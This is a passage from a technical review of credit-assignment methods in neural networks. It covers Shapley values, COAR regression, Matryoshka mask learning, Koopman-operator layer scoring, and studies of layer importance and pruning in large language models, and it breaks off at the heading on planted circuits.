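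Random filters are a weak baseline because nearly all filters matter little. Conductance, which scores neurons by averaging derivatives along a path, is a better comparison. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they ranked them by conductance instead of Shapley values. Removing the top 20 filters for the carousel class left 8 percent accuracy on that class with Shapley values and 40 percent with conductance. In four classes they examined, Shapley values also identified critical filters more effectively than removing filters one at a time.

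The scores depend heavily on the metric. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters using a metric that rises when an attacker's tiny changes to a picture fool the network. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for ordinary accuracy. This dependence on the metric suits their aim of finding faulty filters and removing them to repair networks, but it means no single list of important filters exists.

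Training a SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly disables filters during training, moved the scores closer to zero and made the network less sensitive to losing its top filters. Removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

### From small networks to Mixtral

Guessing a neuron's importance from the size of its weights takes less computation than calculating its Shapley value. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared the two in small networks that recognized handwritten digits. Without a penalty on large weights during training, they were almost unrelated in networks with about 50 neurons in the hidden layer, roughly the minimum for the task, and more strongly related in larger networks. With a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, the relationship was strong at every size, probably because the penalty shrinks weights that aren't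 needed.

The penalty also made accuracy depend on fewer neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance if the network was trained with the penalty, but only to 50 percent if it was trained without it. Removing the other 160 neurons from a network trained with the penalty made no difference.

Dixit and colleagues then applied MSA to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by their count. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, which are alternative MLP blocks, and a small routing network that picks which ones process each token. The model therefore has 256 experts, few enough for Shapley values to be practical. The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

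One expert in the first layer was unusually important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 percent, from 87.8 percent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer caused no significant drop. Up to the sixth layer, the experts that mattered for one task mostly mattered for the others too. In later layers, tasks of the same kind still shared their important experts, but arithmetic, language and factual tasks largely relied on different ones.

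The scores for arithmetic also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the researchers hadn't used to calculate them. The model's initial accuracy was about 65 percent. Removing the lowest-scoring expert improved it slightly, and removing the 70 lowest reduced it by 14 percent. Removing one high-scoring expert reduced accuracy about as much as removing those 70, and without the top 40 the model got nothing right. This is stronger evidence than a removal test on the original tasks, although GSM8K also tests arithmetic.

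MSA can also score a component separately for every part of an output. Dixit and colleagues did this for a face-generating network with 1,987 filters, giving each filter a score for each pixel. Filters in the first layer affected whole facial features, while those in later layers affected edges and textures. This order is usually reversed in networks that classify images.

### Fitting a straight line to random removals

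Scores can also serve as predictions of what would happen if someone removed a given set of components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from this use. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random set of components, records the output for one input, and repeats this many thousands of times with new sets. It then fits a linear regression:

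predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the intact components.

The regression chooses the constant and the scores that minimize the squared error over all recorded runs. Shah and colleagues know that a network isn't linear in its components, and they justify the method by how well it predicts.

The three-neuron network has only eight possible sets, so we can fit the regression to all of them. The scores are 3/4 for h1 and h2 and −1/4 for h3, with a constant of 1/4. The predictions correlate with the actual outputs at 0.91. Using the scores from single removals instead (0, 0 and −1) gives a correlation of 0.21. But predictions can correlate highly with the outputs and still have large errors. For the intact network, the regression predicts 1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 − 1/4 = 3/2, and the true output is 1.

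These scores differ from the Shapley values because the regression weights all eight sets equally, which gives what game theorists call the Banzhaf value. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which uses Shapley values to score the words and image patches in a model's input, describes how Lundberg and Lee recovered Shapley values from a regression by giving more weight to very small and very large sets. In our example, we force the line to be exact for the full network and the empty one, and weight the other six sets equally. The regression then gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3.

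The scores also depend on the share of components removed in each run. If we remove each of the three neurons independently with a probability of 10 percent, then after many runs the regression gives about 0.19 for h1 and h2 and −0.81 for h3, which is close to the result of single removals. At 50 percent, it gives the 3/4, 3/4 and −1/4 above. Averaging the scores over all removal rates from 0 to 100 percent gives the Shapley values. COAR removes only 5 or 10 percent of the components in its main tests, so its scores reflect each component's effect when most of the network is intact, while Shapley values also include its effect when almost all the other components are removed.

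Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. The output metric was the logit for the correct label minus the highest logit for any other label. They ablated random sets of components that had not been used for fitting and measured the correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Network | Components | Share ablated | Runs per image | COAR | Single removals | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
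| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The methods in the last two columns correspond roughly to activation patching and attribution patching, as Shah and colleagues point out, except that these methods change weights instead of activations. Conductance did much worse than either, with correlations of 0.11, 0.00 and 0.07, although its inventors designed it for a different purpose.

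COAR had an advantage in this test because its training runs ablated the same share of components as the test runs. But it still led when the test runs ablated 10 percent of ResNet-50's components instead of 5. COAR's correlation fell to 0.48, while the correlation for single removals fell to 0.10. So scores from single removals quickly become poor predictors as more components are removed.

Even a correlation of 0.75 means the linear model accounts for only 56 percent of the variation in the output. For ResNet-50, the figure is 42 percent. Shah and colleagues suggest that decision trees or other nonlinear models might capture more of the variation, though their scores would be harder to interpret. The method also worked unchanged on two small language models.

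COAR takes more runs than removing components one at a time, which takes one run per component. It used about 22 times as many runs for ResNet-18 and 2.4 times as many for the vision transformer. Using between a fifth and half of those runs would lose little accuracy, but explaining one picture would still take at least 10,000. The benefit is that the scores can help to choose edits that correct mistakes.

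### Learning which components to keep

Mask learning searches directly for a small set of components that can do a task alone. It gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component works normally, at 0 it takes its activation from another prompt, and in between it blends the two. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards 0.

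Arora and colleagues list the practical problems with earlier versions. The penalty needs careful tuning, training can be unstable, and a circuit of a different size requires a new mask. Their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, drops the penalty and trains one set of scores for all sizes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random pair of prompts and a random budget k, the total amount of mask to distribute.
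2. Turn the current scores into mask values that add up to k.
3. Run the model with these mask values and measure the loss.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the scores so that the loss falls.

The mask value of a component with score s is σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c is the same for all components, and the program sets it so that the mask values add up to k. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are:

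| Budget k | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Raising the budget raises every mask value without changing their order. The best two components therefore always include the best one, and the method is named after Russian dolls because of this nesting. After training, the researchers keep the k highest-scoring components fully intact and replace the rest.

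Nesting could be a drawback if the best set of ten components had little in common with the best set of twenty, but this seems uncommon in practice. When Arora and colleagues trained two older methods separately for different sizes, the resulting sets were nearly nested. Their own method needed only 500 training steps to score all the attention heads and MLP blocks of a model on a task, while training masks at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute. Their method also ranked first on a public benchmark for finding circuits when they published it.

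The researcher's choice of loss determines what the scores mean. In the three-neuron network, if the aim is to make y as large as possible with whichever neurons remain, the best order is h1, h2, h3, and the outputs for one, two and three neurons are 1, 2 and 1. If the aim is to reproduce the original output of 1, the best order is h1, h3, h2, which gives exactly 1 at every size. The network is the same, but h3 moves from last to second. h1 and h2 are identical and could swap places in either order, so a ranking has to put one above the other or leave them tied.

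For their main tests, Arora and colleagues maximized the logit difference, which corresponds to making y large. A subset of components can then score higher than the full model if it excludes components that lower the logit difference.

### The link to integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues proved that mask learning is connected to the derivative methods. Training starts with every score at zero, so all N components have the same mask value, t = k/N. The random budget k varies from step to step, so t ranges between 0 and 1. This is the path that integrated gradients follow when all components move together from the replacement to the original.

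In the first step, plain gradient descent changes a component's score in proportion to

t(1 − t) × [effect of the component at t − average effect of all components at t].

The effect here is the attribution patching estimate for restoring the component's own value, calculated on the partly masked network. Averaged over all budgets, the first step gives integrated gradients, except that it subtracts the average over components and weights the middle of the path more than the ends. Choosing small budgets more often shifts the weight towards heavily masked networks.

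After the first step, the scores are no longer equal, and the method measures effects in a network where the most promising components are mostly intact. This lets it improve on integrated gradients. The proof also applies less directly to the standard version of the method, which uses the Adam optimizer. With its usual settings, Adam's first step depends only on how often a component's effect is above average along the path, not on how far above.

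Unlike Shapley values, these scores don't have to add up to a particular total. Adding 5 to every score changes c by −5 and leaves all the mask values the same, so only the differences between scores are informative. Arora and colleagues consider this an advantage. They cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that a method whose scores add up to the total and are also additive across metrics can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to small changes. Shapley values meet both conditions, so the theorem applies to them too. But COAR's results with a closely related kind of score suggest that such methods don't always fail. A method that the theorem doesn't cover can also be inaccurate, so its accuracy still has to be tested.

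### What the axioms leave open

The axioms guarantee a unique division of credit once we have chosen the players and measured the metric for every combination of them, but they don't determine which components should be the players. As separate neurons, h1 and h2 got 4/3 between them and h3 got −1/3. If we treat h1 and h2 as one component, it gets 3/2 and h3 gets −1/2. Merging the two early neurons therefore changes the late neuron's score, even though the late neuron itself is unchanged. In a large network, an attention head's score can depend on whether the experimenter counts each MLP block as one component or as thousands of neurons.

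The axioms also don't depend on the order in which a network computes. In four of the six orders in the table, h3 joins before at least one of the two neurons that supply its input, and the average counts all six orders equally. Someone who thinks of h3 as a mere consequence of h1 and h2 would prefer to credit h1 and h2 with 1/2 each, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one division over the other.

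Ablating many components at once also makes the network more likely to end up in a state no input could produce. A Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so on average half of the other components are missing. This does limited harm if the metric is accuracy, because a broken network scores about zero whatever else we remove. A logit has no such floor, so it can keep changing long after the network's answers have stopped making sense, and the Shapley value includes those changes in its average.

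Even the lighter ablations in COAR are drastic, since ablating 5 percent of ResNet-50 sets 1,136 filters to zero at once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablating a component doesn't truly remove it. Ablation shifts later activations away from their normal values, and COAR's scores predict the effect of that shift.

A single score per component also leaves out how components work together. A network that added three independent contributions of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 would have the same scores, so the scores don't show that h1 and h2 can replace each other. To show that, we need the joint terms, or at least a score for each pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

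### Learning the components as well

Since the choice of components affects the scores so much, some researchers have tried to learn the components too. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that need not match its neurons, heads or layers. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input. The method therefore assigns credit as part of defining the components, because a part counts as unimportant for an input if ablating it doesn't change the network's behaviour on that input.

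Apollo Research tested an early version on toy networks with known mechanisms. The method mostly recovered those mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed them together.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey then studied a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method trains the parts to preserve the model's behaviour even when many of them are ablated, including in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This is stricter than testing random ablations, which may miss the combinations that change the model's behaviour. In attention layers, the parts typically spanned several heads, so a single head may often be the wrong unit to score.

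Braun and colleagues think the approach is more or less ready for models that people use in practice, but they have not yet shown this on a large model.

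## Scoring whole layers

A network has far fewer layers than neurons, so researchers can examine each layer closely. One way to score a layer without removing it is to fit a linear model to what the layer does and then measure that model. Liang and colleagues did this in a 2022 preprint on credit assignment and published a short version in 2024 as a letter in *Frontiers of Computer Science*. The journal's website lists no citations of the letter.

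### Fitting a matrix to each block

The method treats a network as a dynamical system, a state that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed how to describe a nonlinear rule with a linear operator by tracking functions of the state. Suppose each step turns the numbers (p, q) into (p/2, q + p²). The square makes this rule nonlinear. But if we also track r = p², the step turns (p, q, r) into (p/2, q + r, r/4). Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, so multiplying by a matrix performs the step exactly. Most rules would need infinitely many extra functions for this to work, so researchers use a limited number to approximate the rule.

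Liang and colleagues fit a matrix to each part of the network:

1. They divide the network into blocks, each consisting of one layer or several consecutive layers.
2. If a block's input and output differ in size, they attach a linear layer that makes the sizes equal.
3. They run the block on an input, feed the output back in as the next input, and continue until they have 2d + 1 vectors, where d is the width of the block's narrowest layer.
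4. They fit the matrix that best predicts each vector from the previous one.
5. They multiply this matrix by another one that undoes the attached layer.

Step 2 is necessary because a block can't take its own output as input unless the sizes match. To make the resizing as reversible as possible, Liang and colleagues pick a random matrix B and attach its pseudo-inverse A, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. If the block's output is no larger than its input, multiplying by A and then B restores the output exactly. Otherwise, information is lost. For example, one of their test networks starts with a block that turns 81 numbers into 128. Reducing those 128 numbers to 81 and expanding them again loses at least 47 dimensions, and the random choice of B determines which. Liang and colleagues prefer to avoid blocks that expand their input, and they average the fitted matrices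 from ten random choices of B.

The number 2d + 1 comes from theorems by Whitney and Takens about how many measurements are enough to tell apart the states of a d-dimensional system. These theorems don't guarantee that a linear model will fit the measurements. Liang and colleagues also track only the state, without extra functions such as r. They therefore fit their matrix by ordinary linear regression without a constant term, and any nonlinearity in the block becomes error.

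### From matrices to credit

Replacing each block with a matrix turns the whole network into a product, K = Kₘ ⋯ K₂K₁. Liang and colleagues score each block by the determinant of its matrix. The absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which the matrix multiplies volumes. For example, a matrix that doubles all 10 entries of a vector has a determinant of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

They first define a block's sensitivity as the absolute determinant of the derivative of K with respect to Kᵢ. Suppose all the matrices are n by n, and write K = L Kᵢ R, where L is the product of the later blocks and R the product of the earlier ones. Multiplying by L transforms each of the n columns of Kᵢ separately, which contributes a factor of |det L|ⁿ. Multiplying by R transforms each of the n rows, which contributes |det R|ⁿ. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

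sensitivity of block i = product of |det Kₛ|ⁿ over all other blocks s.

A block's own matrix doesn't appear in this formula, and its position in the network makes no difference. If we compare two blocks i and j, all the other blocks cancel, and the ratio of their sensitivities is (|det Kⱼ| / |det Kᵢ|)ⁿ. Liang and colleagues then drop the power n and assume that credit is inversely proportional to sensitivity. This gives

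credit of block i ∝ |det Kᵢ|.

Dropping the power preserves the ranking but changes the proportions. If two 10-dimensional blocks have determinants of 3 and 1, the ratio of their credits is 3 to 1 without the power and 59,049 to 1 with it.

For a matrix M that isn't square, the credit is the square root of the determinant of MᵀM or MMᵀ, whichever product is the smaller matrix. This lets us score the three-neuron network by treating the step from (h1, h2) to (h1, h2, h3) as one block and the final sum as another. The sum is already linear, with the matrix (1, 1, −1), so its credit is √3, or about 1.73. For the first block, we can skip the feedback loop and fit a matrix directly to the four combinations of 0 and 1. The fitted matrix copies h1 and h2 and approximates h3 as h1/3 + h2/3, which gives the block a credit of about 1.11. Multiplying the two matrices gives h1 and h2 a weight of 2/3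 each, so the linear model predicts an output of 4/3 when both neurons are at 1, while the true output is 1.

### The tests on handwritten digits

Liang and colleagues applied the method to LeNet-5, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, treating each layer as a block. The convolution layers, which detect small patterns everywhere in the picture, got the most credit. The dense layers, which connect every input to every output, came second, and the pooling layers, which shrink the picture by merging neighbouring values, came last. They considered this ranking consistent with human intuition and with the purpose of the design. They processed the credit values, gave close ones the same rank, and showed the results as bars without numbers.

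Liang and colleagues also calculated how heavily the linear model of a five-layer network weighted each pixel. In the examples they showed, the heaviest weights fell mainly on the pixels that formed the digit. This is some evidence that the product of the fitted matrices resembles the network as a whole, but it doesn't test how credit is divided among the layers. They didn't remove or change any layers to see whether those with more credit mattered more.

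### Problems with the determinant

In a chain of linear blocks, we can double every output of one 10-dimensional block and halve every output of the next. The changes cancel, so the network computes the same function. But the first block's determinant grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ and the second's shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of their credits changes by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

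The same thing happens in the three-neuron network. If the first block doubles its outputs and the second halves them, y stays the same on every input, but the first block's credit rises from 1.11 to 4.42 and the second's falls from 1.73 to 0.87, which reverses their order. Scores that multiply an activation by its derivative don't change, because doubling the activation this way halves the derivative. Scores that measure the effect of setting the activation to zero don't change either.

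Pooling may have ranked last in LeNet-5 for a similar reason. A pooling unit that averages four values has four weights of 1/4, which contribute a factor of 1/2 to the layer's credit. If the unit added the four values instead, the factor would be 2, and dividing the next layer's weights by 4 would keep the network's output the same. Making this change throughout a pooling layer with 400 units would multiply the layer's credit by 4⁴⁰⁰.

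A change in volume also doesn't depend on which directions matter to later layers. If a block shrinks a direction that no later layer uses, its credit falls even though the network's output is the same. A block that copies its input has a credit of 1, and so does a block that swaps two of its input's entries, even though the swap can change the network's answer if those entries are the logits for two answers.

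Another problem is that the credit can jump when the determinant reaches zero, because Liang and colleagues then multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.001 has a credit of 0.002. Replacing 0.001 with zero raises the credit to 2.

The feedback loop causes errors even before the determinant is calculated. A block never receives its own output in normal use, so the loop measures the block's behavior on inputs it may never receive. Suppose a block with one neuron adds 3 to its input, which is normally about 1. Feeding the output back in gives 1, 4 and 7. A linear model with no constant term fits the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 7 best when it multiplies by about 1.9. For a normal input of 1, this model predicts 1.9, but the real output is 4.

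Even a perfect fit wouldn't justify Liang and colleagues' claim that sensitivity and credit are inversely proportional in backpropagation, which has no such rule. If credit were proportional to sensitivity instead, their ranking would be reversed, with pooling first and convolution last. The inverse link comes from multiplication. In 2 × 5 = 10, the product's sensitivity to the 2 is 5 and its sensitivity to the 5 is 2, so the larger factor always has the lower sensitivity. But the larger factor doesn't necessarily contribute more. Multiplying each factor by its sensitivity gives 10 in both cases, and setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

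### Their case against backpropagation

Liang and colleagues didn't compare their scores with backpropagation because they thought it couldn't solve the problem. One of their reasons was the mistaken claim that the sensitivity it gives for a layer depends only on the part of the network between that layer and the output. The derivative for a weight is the activation entering the weight, which earlier layers produce, multiplied by a signal that comes back from later layers. The earlier layers also change this signal, because they affect which later neurons are active.

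Liang and colleagues also objected that backpropagation measures how parameters affect the loss, while credit should measure how a block contributes to the network's function. Backpropagation is used that way in training, but it can also differentiate a logit or any other smooth output metric, as attribution patching and conductance do. A better objection is that a derivative describes only small changes, but this also applies to their own sensitivity, which is a derivative of a chain of blocks.

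### Replacing layers with linear models

A more direct test of a linear model is to put it in the network and see whether the network still works. Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) did this in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, using a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. They fitted a matrix to predict the last hidden layer's activations from those of the first, then used it in place of all the computation between them. They used activations from 58,052 real images for the fit, without a feedback loop.

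The network's accuracy was 79.7 percent with only the 20 activations and a constant as input, compared with 95.6 percent for the original. Adding every product of two activations raised it to 93.5 percent, and adding products of three raised it to 95.7 percent. These products play the same role as r = p² in Koopman's approach. In the three-neuron network, adding the product h1 × h2 would make the linear fit exact, because h3 equals that product whenever both activations are 0 or 1. Liang and colleagues' method has no such products, and the 79.7 percent result suggests how far accuracy can drop without them.

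The modified network can classify accurately without the matrix reproducing the layers. Sugishita and colleagues found images that it classified correctly even though several of the predicted activations were far off. This can happen because the classification depends only on which output is highest. As they added more functions, accuracy levelled off while the error in the activations was still falling.

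Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, replaced one layer at a time with a linear model. A trained network has no time steps, because each layer acts only once on an input, so they created a sequence by inserting ten new layers before the layer to be replaced. They trained these layers to leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged, then fitted the linear model to predict the original layer's output from the activations in the sequence.

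In a small network that assigned points to the two halves of a yin-yang symbol, replacing the first, second or third hidden layer with a linear model reduced accuracy from 98.4 percent to 91.3, 75.8 or 97.3 percent, respectively. Aswani and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop reflects the complexity of what the layer does. The drop would then be a kind of credit score, but it also depends on the settings. When the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network was replaced, accuracy was 28.2 percent with a history of one step and 95.8 percent with ten. The linear model also takes its input from the ten added layers, which are nonlinear, so it doesn't replace the original layer on its own.

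Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, trained the matrix to match the network's output probabilities and the correct labels instead of its internal activations. They wanted models that could run on optical hardware, which is well suited to linear operations. With products of up to three inputs, their model classified 96.8 percent of digits correctly, compared with 95.9 percent for the network it imitated. The higher accuracy is useful, but it means the model can't be an exact account of how the network works. When they imitated ResNet18, a larger network, their model was less accurate than the original.

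Koopman operators can also describe how weights change during training. In *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2021) used these operators to score individual weights rather than whole layers. They predicted each weight's final value and deleted the weights that would end up small. Near the end of training, this gave nearly the same results as simply deleting the smallest weights.

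### Removing layers from language models

A whole layer is easy to remove from a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream. An experimenter can skip the layer and pass the stream on unchanged. LeNet-5 has no residual stream, so removing one of its layers would cut the connection between input and output.

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) estimated Shapley values for each attention layer and each MLP layer in three models. They measured accuracy on six sets of questions about reading comprehension, science and common sense. To save time, they removed at most four layers at once, and only neighbouring ones. By their formula, a model with 64 such layers needs 248 combinations instead of 2⁶⁴.

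They acknowledge that this shortcut inflates the values but say it preserves their order. It may not, because the ranking can change with the share of components removed, as it does in the three-neuron network. The results are best read as averages over models with few components removed.

Three early layers stood out in each model, and Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers. These layers always included the first attention layer and the first MLP layer (or, in Mixtral, the first layer of experts).

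| Model | Share of total Shapley value held by the top three layers | Average drop in accuracy after removing one cornerstone layer | Average drop after removing one other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

With a cornerstone layer removed, the Llama models mostly did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these layers prepare the input for all the others. If so, removing one hurts performance partly because every later layer receives input unlike anything in training. The layer is necessary, but that doesn't mean it does 30 percent of the work of answering a question. The small drops for other layers are also hard to interpret, since layers with overlapping functions can each look unimportant when removed alone, like h1 and h2.

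### Block Influence and layer pruning

Engineers have another reason to score layers, which is to make models smaller and faster by deleting the least important ones. A popular score for this purpose is Block Influence, which Men and colleagues used in a pruning method called ShortGPT. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, describe how it works. It compares the residual stream before and after a layer on a sample of text, and marks the layer for deletion if the two have a high cosine similarity. We can write it as

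Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output.

This takes little computation, because one run scores every layer. But a small change in direction can have a large effect on the answer. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity between (10, 0) and (10, 1) is 0.995, so the layer's influence is only 0.005. If the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" depends only on the second entry, this layer supplied all of it.

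Early results from layer pruning suggested that many layers were nearly useless. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but that the removal harmed the model's mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues cite several studies in which models kept over 80 percent of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20 to 25 percent of their layers.

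Newer methods also account for how layers work together. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates each layer's contribution in combination with others, using a surrogate to reduce computation. After this method cut Llama 2 7B to 5.5 billion parameters, the model averaged 52.3 percent on eight multiple-choice tasks, compared with 50.5 percent after pruning with an earlier layer-pruning method.

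### What the later layers do

Csordás and colleagues investigated why so many late layers seem dispensable. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared the length of the vector each layer added to the stream with the length of the stream itself. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Also around the middle, layers switched from mostly cancelling what was in the stream to mostly strengthening it.

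They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier positions in the text, the computation at later positions hardly changed, except in some layers near the very top.

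Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a late layer affected the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an early one. The second half of the model therefore matters, but mainly because of what its layers write directly to the output. These layers would score low on influence over other layers but high on direct logit attribution.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use more layers, though they had expected it. The average depth of the influential layers was the same for easy and difficult mathematics problems, and it did not change with the number of reasoning steps a question required. They then trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation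 over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three measures to estimate the depth at which a model stops building its answer and starts refining it. The first is the layer where outputs switch from cancelling the stream to strengthening it. The other two, found with the logit lens, are the layer where the gap between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the top five tokens first overlap by more than 30 percent with the final top five. The table gives the results on GSM8K as a percentage of the model's layers.

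| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Gap halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the percentage stays roughly constant across model sizes and that models don't use their full depth. They found no clear increase in models trained to reason at length, or on harder tasks. But the choice of measure matters more than any of these factors. In the largest model, the first measure puts the last 17 layers in the refining stage, while the third puts only the last three there. Most of the final top five tokens are missing from the intermediate predictions until those last three layers, so the 14 layers before them don't seem wasted. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit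 lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the gap measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

Models may use more of their layers on harder tasks. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on chains of relationships, where longer chains require more reasoning steps but the answer is always a single token. It found some evidence that models used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain grew longer, and that they reached plausible predictions earlier on easier tasks. The pattern was strongest in models whose training was less constrained. Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, so the fixed depth they found in large models may come from how those models were trained.

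The number of layers a model needs also varies from token to token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in early layers were mostly common words, which later layers replaced with words that fitted the context. When a factual answer consisted of several tokens, the first needed more layers than the rest. A layer's average score over all tokens can therefore hide how important it is for the few that are hard to predict.

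### Dispensable on one test, vital on another

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how much a layer's importance depends on the output metric. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared only the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, removing a layer did little harm unless it was one of the first few. When the model had to write out its answer, removing a middle or late layer also caused large drops in accuracy.

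The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, removing an early layer from Llama lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a later one made almost no difference. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B had to write out its reasoning, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last) lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst case. Removing certain single attention heads in layer 35 lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect.

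Part of the explanation is that a model can be damaged a lot without changing its answers on a multiple-choice test. If the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3, removing a layer that adds 1 to the right answer doesn't change the result. When the model writes freely, the right token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and small losses accumulate over many tokens. If the model still has a 99 percent chance of getting each token right after a layer is removed, a single-token answer is almost always correct, but the chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake is only 13 percent. This example exaggerates the effect, because not every mistake spoils a solution.

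This also helps to explain why late layers matter on GSM8K despite the finding that they hardly affect later positions. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed when they skipped a layer, so a wrong prediction at one position couldn't change the input at the next. When a model generates its own text, each wrong token becomes part of the input for later tokens. A late layer can then affect the rest of the answer by changing which tokens are generated, even if its activations have little direct effect on later positions.

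Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 simple sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing one layer near the middle of the model could still greatly reduce its accuracy. Some layers therefore seem important for arithmetic itself, and a test without arithmetic won't detect their loss. In one example, a pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Removing certain layers also made models lose track of brackets in code, while their ability to summarize news articles stayed mostly stable.

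A metric can miss damage even on the right task. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 from a Mistral model, the model kept generating needless text after giving a valid answer. Measures of repetition rose sharply, but its task scores didn't fall.

Further training can help show whether removing a layer cost the model an ability or whether the remaining layers only needed to adjust. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained them on answers written by the original models. Llama recovered to about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that required writing. Across three model families, accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 72.5 to 29 percent, then rose to 51.1 percent, regaining about half the loss. Even when they trained pruned models specifically on GSM8K, Llama reached only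 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent originally, and Mistral reached 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1.

More training might recover the rest of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately limited most of their experiments to a single graphics processor, which restricted how much training they could do. They also tested a public model that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. It scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the original model's score, although its developers had reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code.

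## Testing the scores themselves

Researchers usually test credit scores with ablation. They remove the highest-scoring components and check whether the behaviour gets worse, or keep only those components and check whether the behaviour remains. These tests can show that a score is useful but not that it is correct, because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Some researchers have therefore built networks around circuits they chose themselves, so that they can compare a method's results with a known answer.

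### Planted circuits

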